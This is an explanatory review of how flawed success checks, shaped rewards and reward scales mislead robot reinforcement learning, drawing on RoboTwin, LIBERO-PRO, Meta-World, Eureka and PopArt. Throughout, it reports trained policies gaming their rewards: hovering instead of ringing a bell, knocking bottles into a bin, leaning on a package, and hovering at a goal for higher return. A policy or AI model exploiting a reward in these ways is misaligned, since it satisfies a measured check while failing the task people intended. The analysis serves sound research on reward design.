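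The table compares the original policy with one of its accelerated versions on three RoboTwin tasks.

| Task | Correction | Original policy | Accelerated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place shoe | Accept a shoe pointing either way | 65% → 74% | 68% → 69% |
| Put bottles dustbin | Require the gripper to have been above the bin | 24% → 24% | 28% → 22% |
| Place fan | Give the object a realistic mass | 40% → 38% | 61% → 33% |

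In the bin task, the instruction is to pick up the bottle. The accelerated policy sometimes knocked it off the table instead, and it rolled into the region that counts as success. No check on the bottle's final position could detect this, so a corrected check has to test how the bottle got there.

All three corrections put the original policy ahead, whereas Song and colleagues' repairs left every ranking unchanged. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues compared close variants of one policy on individual tasks, and chose many of those tasks because the scores looked odd. Small leads can also reverse by chance. With 100 attempts per method (an assumed number), the difference between two success rates would have a standard error of about six points, so the 5-point and 2-point leads in the first two rows are weak evidence. The 21-point lead that disappeared in the last row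 is much harder to attribute to chance.

The biggest correction hardly affected the ranking. On a group of LIBERO-PRO tasks, fixing the bugs raised the original policy's score from 0.4% to 53.2%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a move from last place to first, but the accelerated versions also rose, to between 52.2% and 52.8%. The bugs mattered mainly because they had made every version score near zero on tasks it could do about half the time.

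### What an agent misses when it has only the instruction

In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) had a general coding agent control simulated robots by writing programs. The agent, Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 5, received the instruction and the robot's sensor readings, but no demonstrations and no access to the success checks. It succeeded in 87.0% of episodes on LIBERO-PRO. Chu and colleagues then classified 413 failures from that benchmark and two others.

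In 79 of these failures, the agent did the task as it understood it but missed a criterion that the instruction doesn't state. In another 19, the check contradicted the instruction. Together these make up 24% of the failures. The rest came from the agent's own errors (100), physical limits such as objects too wide for the gripper (75), and undocumented behaviour of the machine that used up the agent's budget, such as a freezer door that kept closing by itself (140).

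The success check for the drawer requires it to be pulled out more than 140 mm, but the instruction doesn't state this threshold. In 14 episodes, the agent stopped after pulling the drawer out 62 to 136 mm because a bottle was in the way. The drawer's full travel is 160 mm, and when Chu and colleagues replayed the final states of 50 human demonstrations, the median opening was 156 mm. A policy that imitates these demonstrations would learn to open the drawer almost fully without being given the threshold.

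Some success checks contradict their instructions. One task has two identical moka pots and the instruction "put the left moka pot on the stove", but the check tests whether the right-hand pot is on the stove. In nine failed attempts, the agent had moved the left pot, once to within 1.2 mm of the centre of the burner.

The study shows how much of the success criterion is missing from the instructions. It can't show how training on rewards from these checks affects a policy, because nobody had trained this agent on them. It also looks only at failures, so it couldn't have found a phantom success. Not all 79 cases are clear silent failures. In 17 of them, the agent's final inspection was too coarse, for instance when it took a slightly open drawer to be shut, and a person might well agree with the check that the task had failed.

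Unstated and contradictory criteria account for a larger share of the failures on LIBERO-PRO (59 of 104) than on RoboCasa365 (38 of 302). If all 59 had counted as successes, the agent's score on LIBERO-PRO's 800 episodes would have risen from 87.0% to about 94.4%.

A policy trained with these checks as its reward would learn their hidden criteria by trial and error. It would learn to pull the drawer further, which would do little harm, but it would also learn to move the right-hand moka pot when told to move the left one.

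### What one false pass does in training

*SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) uses the success check as the entire reward, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) does the same on RoboTwin. Both use a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the policy makes several attempts at the same task, here eight, and training compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$ in a group of $G$, its advantage is

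$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose all eight attempts fail, but the check wrongly accepts one. The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125\times0.875}\approx0.331$. The advantages are

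$$A_{\text{false pass}}=\frac{1-0.125}{0.331}\approx+2.65,\qquad A_{\text{others}}=\frac{0-0.125}{0.331}\approx-0.38$$

(Software that divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation gives +2.47 and −0.35.) A genuine success in the same position would receive the same +2.65. With a correct check, all eight rewards would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

The effect depends on how many other attempts pass. If a fraction $p$ of the group passes, each passing attempt gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is only 0.77 when five of the eight pass. A false pass therefore has the most influence when the policy rarely succeeds, which is typical early in training and on hard tasks. A silent failure, where the check wrongly rejects a valid attempt, has the most influence once the policy is already good. If the other seven attempts pass, the rejected one gets an advantage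 of −2.65, which pushes the policy away from a valid alternative.

SimpleVLA-RL discards any group in which all attempts pass or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This keeps the training signal from vanishing but also concentrates the effect of false passes. If a policy never truly succeeded but got a false pass on 5% of its attempts, about $1-0.95^8\approx34\%$ of its groups of eight would contain at least one false pass, and it would train only on those groups.

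Real training runs can start from nearly as low a success rate. The model in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) initially succeeded in about 2% of attempts on three LIBERO suites. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 70% within 148 training steps, so the model evidently found enough real successes to learn from. But at the initial success rate, a flaw in the check that wrongly passed just 2% of attempts would produce about as many false passes as real ones.

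### Random errors and repeatable ones

A single false pass does little damage because GRPO limits how far one update can change the probability of an action. The damage depends mainly on whether the success check rewards the same mistake repeatedly.

Research on language models has mostly studied errors that occur at random. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) deliberately corrupted the verdicts used to train a small model with GRPO. When 10% of wrong answers passed, the average score fell from 48.4 to 46.8. When 10% of right answers failed, it fell to 47.8. Both losses are modest, and some algebra shows why. If a policy is right with probability $c$, and the check wrongly accepts a fraction $f$ of failures and wrongly rejects a fraction $m$ of successes, then the expected reward is

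$$(1-m)\,c+f\,(1-c)=f+(1-m-f)\,c$$

As long as $m+f$ is below 1, the expected reward rises with $c$, so the policy still gets the most reward by being right as often as possible. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) relies on the same assumption of random flips to correct for a faulty check during training.

The errors that SimAudit found differ in that they depend on what the robot does. If the check always passes a gripper hovering above the bell, a policy that always hovers earns a reward of 1 on every attempt, the same as a policy that always rings the bell. The reward doesn't favor ringing, and if hovering is easier to find, training will probably settle on it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty checks in language-model training, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the check accepts, including false positives.

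### Evidence from trained policies

There is little direct evidence that this happens to robots. Song et al. and Chen et al. scored finished policies, but neither trained a policy with a repaired check as its reward to see whether it behaved differently.

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind first trained agents to imitate people, then trained them on six scripted tasks in the Playhouse, with code supplying the reward. The agents did well on those tasks but struggled when people gave the instructions. The paper's tentative explanation is that they couldn't generalise from six tasks to the range of things people ask for. If so, they would have struggled even if the code had judged every attempt correctly.

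The SimpleVLA-RL experiments show that a trained policy can depart from the method it was shown. In "move can pot", every demonstration grasps the can, lifts it and sets it down beside the pot. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can across the table instead. *SimpleVLA-RL* presents this as a useful discovery, and since the task is only to move the can, it seems fair to count it as a success. But the policy found the shortcut because pushing earned the same reward as lifting, and a bottle that rolls into a bin would likewise earn the same reward as one placed there. The system also trained on "put bottles dustbin", where its success rate rose from 42.2% to 60.9%. The success rate alone doesn't show whether any of the extra successes came from knocking bottles off the table.

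Other tasks with known defects are regularly used for training. *RL with RoboTwin Benchmark*, part of the documentation for the RLinf training framework, provides ready-made settings for "click bell", "adjust bottle", "place empty cup" and "pick dual bottles". On "pick dual bottles", reinforcement learning raised success from 20.3% to 93.0%. If the check still required both bottles to be at the centre of the table, the policy had learned to satisfy a condition that is not in the instruction. However, RLinf uses its own branch of RoboTwin, whose checks may differ from those that Song and colleagues audited.

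A flawed check may not always ruin the policy. SimpleVLA-RL trained a policy on "click bell" entirely in simulation and tested it on a physical robot, where hovering above the bell doesn't ring it. The policy succeeded in 30% of 50 attempts before reinforcement learning and 60% afterwards. If the simulated check had the flaw that SimAudit later found, the policy still learned to ring the bell more often, perhaps because it already touched the bell often enough for real successes to outnumber false ones.

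## Dense rewards that depart from the success check

A policy that starts from random movement may never earn a sparse reward, as with Popov and colleagues' stacking arm. The difficulty grows quickly with the number of steps that must succeed in a row. Suppose a task has three parts, and random movement completes each part one time in ten once the previous part is done. Then one episode in a thousand succeeds, and 3,000 episodes yield about three rewards.

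Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents for 3,000 episodes to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square on a small grid. With a reward only at the goal, the agent succeeded in 99.8% of episodes on a 5×5 grid but in 2.3% on an 8×8 grid. Hand-written bonuses for the intermediate steps raised success on the 8×8 grid to 100%. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar pattern for robot arms. Average success on 12 tabletop tasks was 17% when the success check supplied the reward and 74% with the benchmark's own dense rewards.

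Intermediate rewards don't always help. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, where the agent searches four connected rooms for a goal, it succeeded in 27.2% of episodes without bonuses and 17.7% with them.

### Building a staged reward

To teach an arm to put an object somewhere, designers usually reward it for reaching the object, grasping it and moving it. An invented reward of this type is

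$$r_t=2u_t+g_t\,(1+4v_t)$$

until the object is in place, and 10 per step after that. Here $u_t$ rises from 0 to 1 as the gripper nears the object, $g_t$ is 1 while the gripper holds the object and 0 otherwise, and $v_t$ rises from 0 to 1 as the object nears its goal. The agent gets 2 per step with its gripper at the object, 3 once it has a grip, 7 for holding the object at the goal and 10 once it has placed it. The levels keep rising so that the agent never has to give up reward to move on to the next stage.

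The factor $g_t$ is a gate that prevents the agent from earning the moving reward by shoving the object across the table. Lee and colleagues describe a reward that lacked such a gate. They wanted a simulated humanoid to push a package with both hands, but it leaned its torso against the package instead. The revised reward multiplied forward progress by the weaker of the two hand contacts, so the humanoid earned nothing for progress unless both hands were touching the package.

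Gates and rising levels can't remove every conflict between stages. In a basketball task, Lee and colleagues found that the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it. A stage can also fail because its reward relies on a wrong measurement. Popov and colleagues' arm, for example, flipped a Lego brick instead of lifting it.

### Hovering beside the goal

Even when every stage works as intended, the total can favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose the arm holds the object near its goal, with a discount factor of 0.99. It can place the object or keep holding it there. Holding it forever is worth

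$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.99^t\times 7=\frac{7}{1-0.99}=700$$

If the episode continues after success, placing the object yields a discounted return of 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000, so the arm should place it. If the episode ends on success, the arm receives the reward of 10 only once. It would then earn far more by hovering, which the success check would record as a failure every time.

A designer can reverse this with a terminal bonus $B$, which the agent receives when it succeeds. If the arm hovers for $k$ steps and then places the object, its return is

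$$V(k)=7\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^k(10+B)=700+\gamma^k(B-690)$$

Each step of delay increases the return if $B$ is below 690 and reduces it if $B$ is above 690, so the arm should place the object at once only in the second case.

| Behaviour | Episode continues after success | Episode ends on success | Episode ends on success, with a bonus of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place at once | 1,000 | 10 | 710 |
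| Hover for 100 steps, then place | 810 | 447 | 704 |
| Hover forever | 700 | 700 | 700 |

A bonus of 100 looks generous next to a reward of 7 per step, but it would change nothing.

A time limit doesn't solve the problem either. With 200 steps left and no bonus, the best plan is to hover for 199 steps and place the object on the last one. This earns a return of about 606.6, compared with 606.2 for hovering throughout, so training provides almost no signal for learning the final movement. A policy that can't observe the time remaining couldn't carry out the plan anyway.

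The designer could instead subtract 10 from every reward. Hovering would then give a reward of -3 per step, and placing would give 0. But the agent would also have an incentive to end the episode early in any way it could, including by dropping the object off the table.

Whether an episode ends at success is often a simulator setting rather than part of the reward code. Moving a staged reward from a simulator that continues after success to one that stops there, as RoboTwin 2.0 does, could therefore change the best behaviour from placing to hovering without any edit to the reward.

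Wang and colleagues found a similar failure in a reward that a language model wrote for the key-and-door task. The reward gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent walked in circles, succeeding in about 5% of episodes. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, walking forward indefinitely earns a discounted return of up to 2, while the environment's reward for reaching the goal is at most 1.

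### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that is higher where the agent is closer to finishing. Each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the original reward. The agent gains when it makes progress and loses when it undoes that progress. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the added terms sum to

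$$\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\bigr)+\gamma\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\bigr)+\dots=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If the episode never ends and the potential is bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. Shaping then subtracts the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$, from every policy's return, and this amount depends only on the starting state. The best policy therefore stays best, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the order of all the other policies is also unchanged.

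The staged reward above can serve as the potential, with a value of 2 when the gripper is at the object, 3 when it grips the object and 7 when it holds the object at the goal. Suppose the only other reward is 1 for success. An arm that hovers at the goal receives 0.99 × 7 − 7 = −0.07 per step, or a discounted total of −7 if it hovers forever. If it places the object, the episode ends and the potential drops from 7 to 0, so the arm receives −7 + 1 = −6. Placing the object therefore earns 1 more than hovering forever, which is exactly the original reward for success.

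The potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends, and this is easy to get wrong. Suppose the designer sets it to zero after a success but not when time runs out. With 100 steps left, hovering until the time limit is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 7 − 7 ≈ −4.4, which is higher than −6. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains this problem and attributes the zero-potential fix to a 2017 paper by Grześ.

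The drawback of setting the final potential to zero is that all failed episodes from the same starting state then have the same shaped return, however close they came to success. Shaping can still guide an algorithm that learns from individual steps, but GRPO, as described in the previous section, compares only the total rewards of attempts at the same task. If those attempts start from the same state, shaping adds the same constant to each total, and subtracting the group's mean removes it.

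The theorem also says nothing about how fast the agent learns. A potential that rises as the arm moves away from the object preserves the best policy just as well as a sensible one, although it would presumably make that policy much harder to find. A small network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training may settle on a poor one. The ranking of policies remains correct in both cases, but shaping can change which of them the agent ends up with. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also stresses that the classical guarantee assumes a potential that stays fixed, while many recent methods revise the added reward during training. (A later result, which *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes, allows potentials that depend on time.)

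Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies of the original reward, so it also preserves that reward's errors. If the success check accepts a gripper hovering above a bell, a policy that never rings the bell can still be optimal after shaping.

### Experts designing by trial and error

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by adjusting it until the trained agent behaved well. The researchers then watched 30 people from four US universities, most of them doctoral students, design rewards this way. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents.

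Their task was a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had 200 steps and was supposed to spend as few of them hungry as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it became thirsty with probability 0.1. The participants had to assign a reward to each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

Booth and colleagues tested each submitted reward by computing the best policy for it and comparing that policy's score with the best achievable. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed. But 47% also passed when food and water were in opposite corners, so the other 53% of the experts had failed to encode the task. On the larger grid, 4 of 12 participants passed both tests, compared with 10 of 18 on the smaller one.

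The usual mistake resembles the hovering example. One participant reasoned that being hungry but not thirsty was fairly good and gave it a reward of 0.3 per step, which made staying at the water and drinking repeatedly the best policy. Most participants (83%) chose rewards by ranking how good each state was, and only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Every available algorithm could learn from the success measure, so it would have worked as the reward, but 97% of the experts added intermediate rewards.

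Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a reward works well with one algorithm but badly with others. They retrained agents with every reward a participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. A participant counted as overfitting if an earlier reward clearly beat the submitted one under at least one of the three. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that passed the easier test, 15 (68%) had overfit. One of them abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

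This definition is broad, because a participant could choose the best reward for their own algorithm and still count as overfitting. Stronger evidence comes from a larger experiment, in which the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them performed, then repeated the ranking with a different discount factor or learning rate. The rank correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, so a reward's rank under one setting barely predicted its rank under another. All of this evidence comes from one small grid world, and the size of the effect may differ for robot arms. Still, it suggests caution when comparing algorithms on a benchmark such as Meta-World, which has had two sets of dense rewards.

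### Reward code from language models

Trial and error is slow for people, and language models can now do much of it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and the system trained a policy with each. A separate task metric $F$ scored the policies, and the system kept the reward whose policy scored best:

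$$R^*=\arg\max_R\,F\bigl(\mathcal{A}(R)\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy that training produces with reward $R$. GPT-4 then received the winning code, its scores and a record of how each part of the reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 more. One search ran for five rounds, which makes 80 candidate rewards.

Across 29 simulated tasks, Eureka's rewards outperformed the benchmark designers' rewards on 83%, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. But $F$ was used both to select the rewards and to evaluate the results. On the 20 tasks for two robot hands, $F$ was a binary success check.

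Errors in the metric can therefore pass into the reward. Suppose the task is to ring a bell, but stopping the gripper just above it also counts as success. One candidate reward produces a policy that rings the bell in 80% of episodes, and another produces a policy that hovers above it in 95%. Eureka would keep the second reward and generate variations on it. The selected code might contain nothing that looks wrong, only a large reward for bringing the gripper close to the bell.

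Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the metric $F$ may not match what people want. In one experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and gave written feedback in place of $F$. A large majority of 20 other people preferred the resulting gait, which was slightly slower, to that of the original Eureka policy.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods under matched training budgets, and two of its authors rated videos of the trained policies. Their ratings of task completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on Meta-World but only 0.26 on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. Of 67 policies trained to walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of HumanoidBench's reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies earned about as much by hopping while facing backwards or rocking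 in place. No language model had written a reward for those two, so the problem is at least partly in the benchmark's own score.

Li and colleagues collect similar cases, including a reward for folding a chair that instead encouraged unfolding it. In AnyTask, a 2025 system, a reward search produced pushing in a picking task.

Comparing the training reward with the success rate can reveal some faults. Wang and colleagues flag a reward if it averages above 0.5 while fewer than 20% of episodes succeed, then ask the language model to revise it. On the 8×8 key-and-door task, success rose from 58.3% with a single attempt at the reward to 97.6% after revision. Much of the gain seems to come from warning the model about common mistakes. With those warnings but no specific diagnosis, success was still 87.6%, and the gap between this and 97.6% could be due to chance. The method also needs a correct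 success check, because a policy that exploits the check would have both a high reward and a high success rate.

### Choosing rewards by watching the robot

Several 2026 systems keep the reward as ordinary code but add a model that evaluates videos of the trained policy to help choose and revise that code. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 divide each instruction into subtasks and score the videos on each subtask. On the 12 tabletop tasks, their success rate was 90%, only slightly above Eureka's 87%.

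The difference was larger on four humanoid tasks. GPT-4.1 rated how well the behaviour matched the instruction on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave Lee and colleagues' system 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, although Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. In the package task, Eureka's humanoid threw the package to the target instead of pushing it there. Early in the search, the policy from Lee and colleagues' system also reached full success, but it leaned on the package and was rated only 0.30. Later revisions raised the rating to 0.68, though the success rate alone would have given no reason to continue the search. The same company made the rating model and the model that guided the search, so the two may miss some of the same problems.

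In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) keep every reward, policy and video assessment in a tree, so that the search can return to an earlier reward when a revision makes things worse. They tested the system on seven movement tasks, such as making a four-legged robot trot. A panel of three video models gave ROOT an average of 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the best earlier method. People who compared pairs of videos on three of the tasks preferred ROOT 51% to 63% of the time, depending on the task. The researchers also evaluated the results using the simulator's record of the robot's movement and foot contacts.

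The history of earlier attempts seems to matter a great deal. Removing it lowered the average score on three tasks, calculated from the simulator's record, from 51.2% to 10.7%. However, the reported variation comes from rerunning one selected policy, not from repeating the search, so it's unclear how much of this difference is due to chance.

The three measures sometimes disagree. On a sideways crab-crawl, ROOT scored lower than an older method, Text2Reward, on foot contacts (47.7% against 65.2%) but higher in the video models' ratings (4.44 against 2.72). Sadikoglu and colleagues suggest that contacts alone miss part of what makes a movement look like a crab's. On the trotting task, Eureka and another older method, Language to Rewards, received similar video ratings (4.67 and 4.61) but very different scores from the simulator's record (79.6% and 9.8%). The simulator score multiplies survival,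 speed, foot coordination and smoothness, so a single fault can bring it close to zero, and a robot moving at the wrong speed may look fine on video.

During work on *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a vision model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the task's result. The researchers noticed only when they watched the clips themselves, and they had to render them again.

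## Rewards on different scales across tasks

Multiplying every reward in a single task by 100 does not change the best policy for that task. When one policy is trained on many tasks, the same scaling can change the best policy, because the multi-task objective averages the returns and tasks with larger rewards count for more, whether or not anyone intended that.

Suppose one task gives a reward of 1,200 per step once the object is in place, and another gives 10. If the episodes are equally long, a policy change that adds 1% to the first task's return (12 per step) and reduces the second task's return to zero (a loss of 10 per step) still raises the average, although the designer never decided that the first task was 120 times as important. A network with unlimited capacity and training time wouldn't face this trade-off, because it could learn the best behaviour for each task separately. Real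 networks have limited capacity, and an update for one task can interfere with what the network has learned for others.

Scale also affects how the agent learns. Many algorithms train a value function, which predicts the return from each state, and use it to judge which actions turned out better than expected. Training usually minimises the squared error of these predictions. If returns are proportional to rewards and the value function is 10% off on both tasks, the ratio of the losses is

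$$\frac{(0.1\times1200)^2}{(0.1\times10)^2}=\frac{14{,}400}{1}=14{,}400$$

The correction to each prediction is proportional to the error rather than its square, so it is 120 times as large for the first task. That is still enough for the first task to dominate the updates of a shared network.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, point out that the size of an update depends on how often rewards arrive and how well the agent already plays, as well as on the size of the rewards. They trained one agent on 57 Atari games. The running average of returns passed 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never went above 15 in Bowling. In some games it changed by several orders of magnitude during training, so a fixed scaling factor for each game wouldn't have kept the games on a similar scale.

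A common workaround is to clip every reward to a narrow range, such as −1 to 1, but this changes the task. If a game gives 10 points for one target and 500 for another, clipping makes the two rewards equal, so the agent learns to collect rewards often rather than to collect large ones.

### Meta-World's two reward sets

Meta-World's designers wrote two sets of dense rewards, now known as V1 and V2. They adapted V1 from a single pick-and-place reward, which the benchmark's documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions*, identifies as the one for the version of the task with a wall in the way. Under that reward, the gripper had to move above the object, descend, close, rise high enough to clear any wall, move over the goal and descend again. According to McLean and colleagues, the adapted rewards worked reasonably well for some tasks, but for others no amount of optimisation would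 have produced a high success rate. In pick-and-place, the V1 reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step on success.

V2 consists of 50 mostly separate reward functions. Its designers wanted PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard training algorithm, to be able to learn each task within 20 million steps. They also wanted the rewards to have similar scales across tasks and to avoid encouraging motions that the success check doesn't require, such as rising to clear a wall. The rewards were also meant to depend only on the current state, whereas V1 kept track of whether the gripper had already closed.

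To meet these aims, the designers expressed each condition as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means satisfied. They combined conditions that must hold together with the Hamacher product:

$$a\circ b=\frac{ab}{a+b-ab}$$

If $a$ is 1, the result is $b$, so a satisfied condition no longer affects the reward. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, the result is about 0.33. Multiplying by 10 gives every task a maximum reward of 10 per step. PPO reached roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks.

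V2 then replaced V1 in the benchmark's code. The Meta-World team's launch announcement told users that all 50 rewards were new and advised them to rerun their baselines rather than rely on published curves, although McLean and colleagues describe such changes as undocumented. But V2 had already been in the code since March of that year, and the two sets of results appeared in different versions of the same paper. Some users noticed the change. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues, 2021) explains in an appendix that its baseline results differ from the original ones because the rewards had changed. Other papers put results from V1 and V2 side by side in the same table.

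### The Meta-World+ experiments

McLean and colleagues reran several algorithms under both reward sets, with ten random seeds each and 50 test episodes per task. They report interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs. Three of the algorithms differ mainly in how tasks share a network. Soft Modularization blends shared modules differently for each task, PaCo combines shared parameters with task-specific ones, and MOORE keeps several shared representations that it forces to differ from one another.

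The table gives success rates in per cent. The published figures come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE.

| Method | 10 tasks, V1 | 10 tasks, V2 | 10 tasks, published | 50 tasks, V1 | 50 tasks, V2 | 50 tasks, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4 | 84.9 | 71.8 | 60.6 | 65.8 | 61.0 |
| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 | 85.4 | 18.6 | 58.4 | 57.3 |
| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 | 88.7 | 61.2 | 65.3 | 72.9 |

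In the published ten-task comparison, Soft Modularization came last of three methods, 17 points behind MOORE, but its score came from training on the V1 rewards and the other two scores came from V2. When all three methods train on the same rewards, whether V1 or V2, Soft Modularization comes first on ten tasks. The measure of success was the same throughout, so the change of reward alone had made an older method look outdated.

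Under matched conditions, the reward set changes the gaps between methods more than their ranking. On ten tasks, PaCo trails Soft Modularization by 45 points with V1 and by 11 with V2, so a researcher who had only V1 might reasonably have abandoned PaCo. On fifty tasks with V2, Soft Modularization and MOORE score about the same, and their order is uncertain because McLean and colleagues give MOORE's score as 65.3% in one table and 72.0% in another.

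Some of V1's poor results may come from tuning. McLean and colleagues used the settings from each method's own paper, and the PaCo and MOORE papers used V2. Tuning can't be the full explanation, because Soft Modularization also did better with V2 even though its settings came from work with V1.

McLean and colleagues think the likely reason is that similar reward scales make the value function easier to learn, and they show that its loss was much lower with V2. The lower loss is weak evidence by itself, because smaller rewards produce smaller squared errors even when the percentage error is the same. V2 also changed which behaviours earn reward and, according to the launch announcement, made the individual tasks easier to solve. Dividing each task's V1 reward by its own constant, and changing nothing else, would separate the effect of scale from the effect of these other changes.

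Meta-learning trains an agent to pick up new tasks quickly, and the agent was tested here on five tasks it hadn't trained on. One method, MAML, learns a starting point for the network that a little further training can adapt. It did about equally well with V1 and V2. In this implementation, MAML fits a new linear value estimate to each batch of data, so it has no value network for large rewards to disrupt. Another method, RL², did much worse with V1, probably because it takes its past actions and rewards as input, and the raw rewards went straight into the network.

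Both results fit the scale explanation. If V1 had failed mainly by rewarding the wrong motions, it should have hurt MAML's performance too. However, all the meta-learning scores were modest, and MAML may have been too weak to benefit from better rewards.

### Rescaling returns with PopArt

V2's designers equalised the scales by hand. PopArt, the method that Hessel and colleagues adapted for multi-task training, does so automatically. For each task $i$, it keeps a running mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the returns. The network predicts a normalised value $n_i(s)$, which PopArt converts back to the task's own units:

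$$v_i(s)=\sigma_i\,n_i(s)+\mu_i$$

After observing a return $G$, it updates the statistics with a small step size $\beta$ (0.0003 in the experiments):

$$\mu_i\leftarrow(1-\beta)\mu_i+\beta G,\qquad \nu_i\leftarrow(1-\beta)\nu_i+\beta G^2,\qquad \sigma_i=\sqrt{\nu_i-\mu_i^2}$$

Here $\nu_i$ is the running mean of the squared returns. Training then uses the normalised error

$$\delta_i=\frac{G-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}-n_i(s)$$

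to update both the value function and the policy. An error of 120 on a task with a standard deviation of 300 now has the same effect as an error of 1 on a task with a standard deviation of 2.5.

Changing $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ would also change every prediction for that task. Suppose the mean is 100, the standard deviation 50 and the network's output 0.4, which gives a value of 120. If the statistics moved to 200 and 100, the same output would mean 240, although the agent had learned nothing new about that state. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the weights $w_i$ and bias $b_i$ of the network's last layer:

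$$w_i'=\rho\,w_i,\qquad b_i'=\rho\,b_i+\frac{\mu_i-\mu_i'}{\sigma_i'}$$

The primes mark the new quantities, and $\rho$ is the old standard deviation divided by the new one. In the example, the output becomes −0.8, and 100 × (−0.8) + 200 is again 120.

Hessel and colleagues scored each Atari game so that random play is 0% and human play is 100%. PopArt raised the agent's median score from 59.7% to 110.7% with clipped rewards, and from 0.3% to 107.0% with the original rewards. Without PopArt, the agent trained on the original rewards had therefore learned almost nothing on at least half the games. PopArt also gives each task its own value output, but the gain came from the normalisation, because an agent with only the separate outputs did slightly worse than the original agent. On 30 first-person tasks in 3D scenes, PopArt raised the mean score from 60.6% to 73.5%.

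GRPO, a newer method, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying all the rewards by 120 also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by 120, so the advantages don't change. This works because each group contains attempts at only one task. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) warns against normalising across all tasks at once. Suppose two attempts at one task earn 900 and 1,100, and two at another earn 4 and 8. Both attempts at the second task fall far below the overall mean of 503, so training may discourage even the better one.

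*Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) trains simulated humanoids with a network that predicts which range a value falls in instead of a single number, so the loss depends much less on the size of the rewards. *AlphaNIST* (2026) gives the same binary reward for threading, meshing gears and inserting parts whenever the assembly error falls below a common threshold. This removes differences in reward size, but a task the robot usually completes will still have higher returns than one it rarely completes.

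With any of these methods, the designer still has to decide how important each task should be. PopArt gives tasks roughly equal influence, which may not be what the designer wants if one task is handling a knife and another is closing a drawer. Putting tasks on the same scale also doesn't ensure that they progress equally. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies language agents, notes that normalising each task's advantages doesn't account for some tasks needing more exploration than others. Two tasks can also push the shared network in opposite directions even when their updates are the same size.

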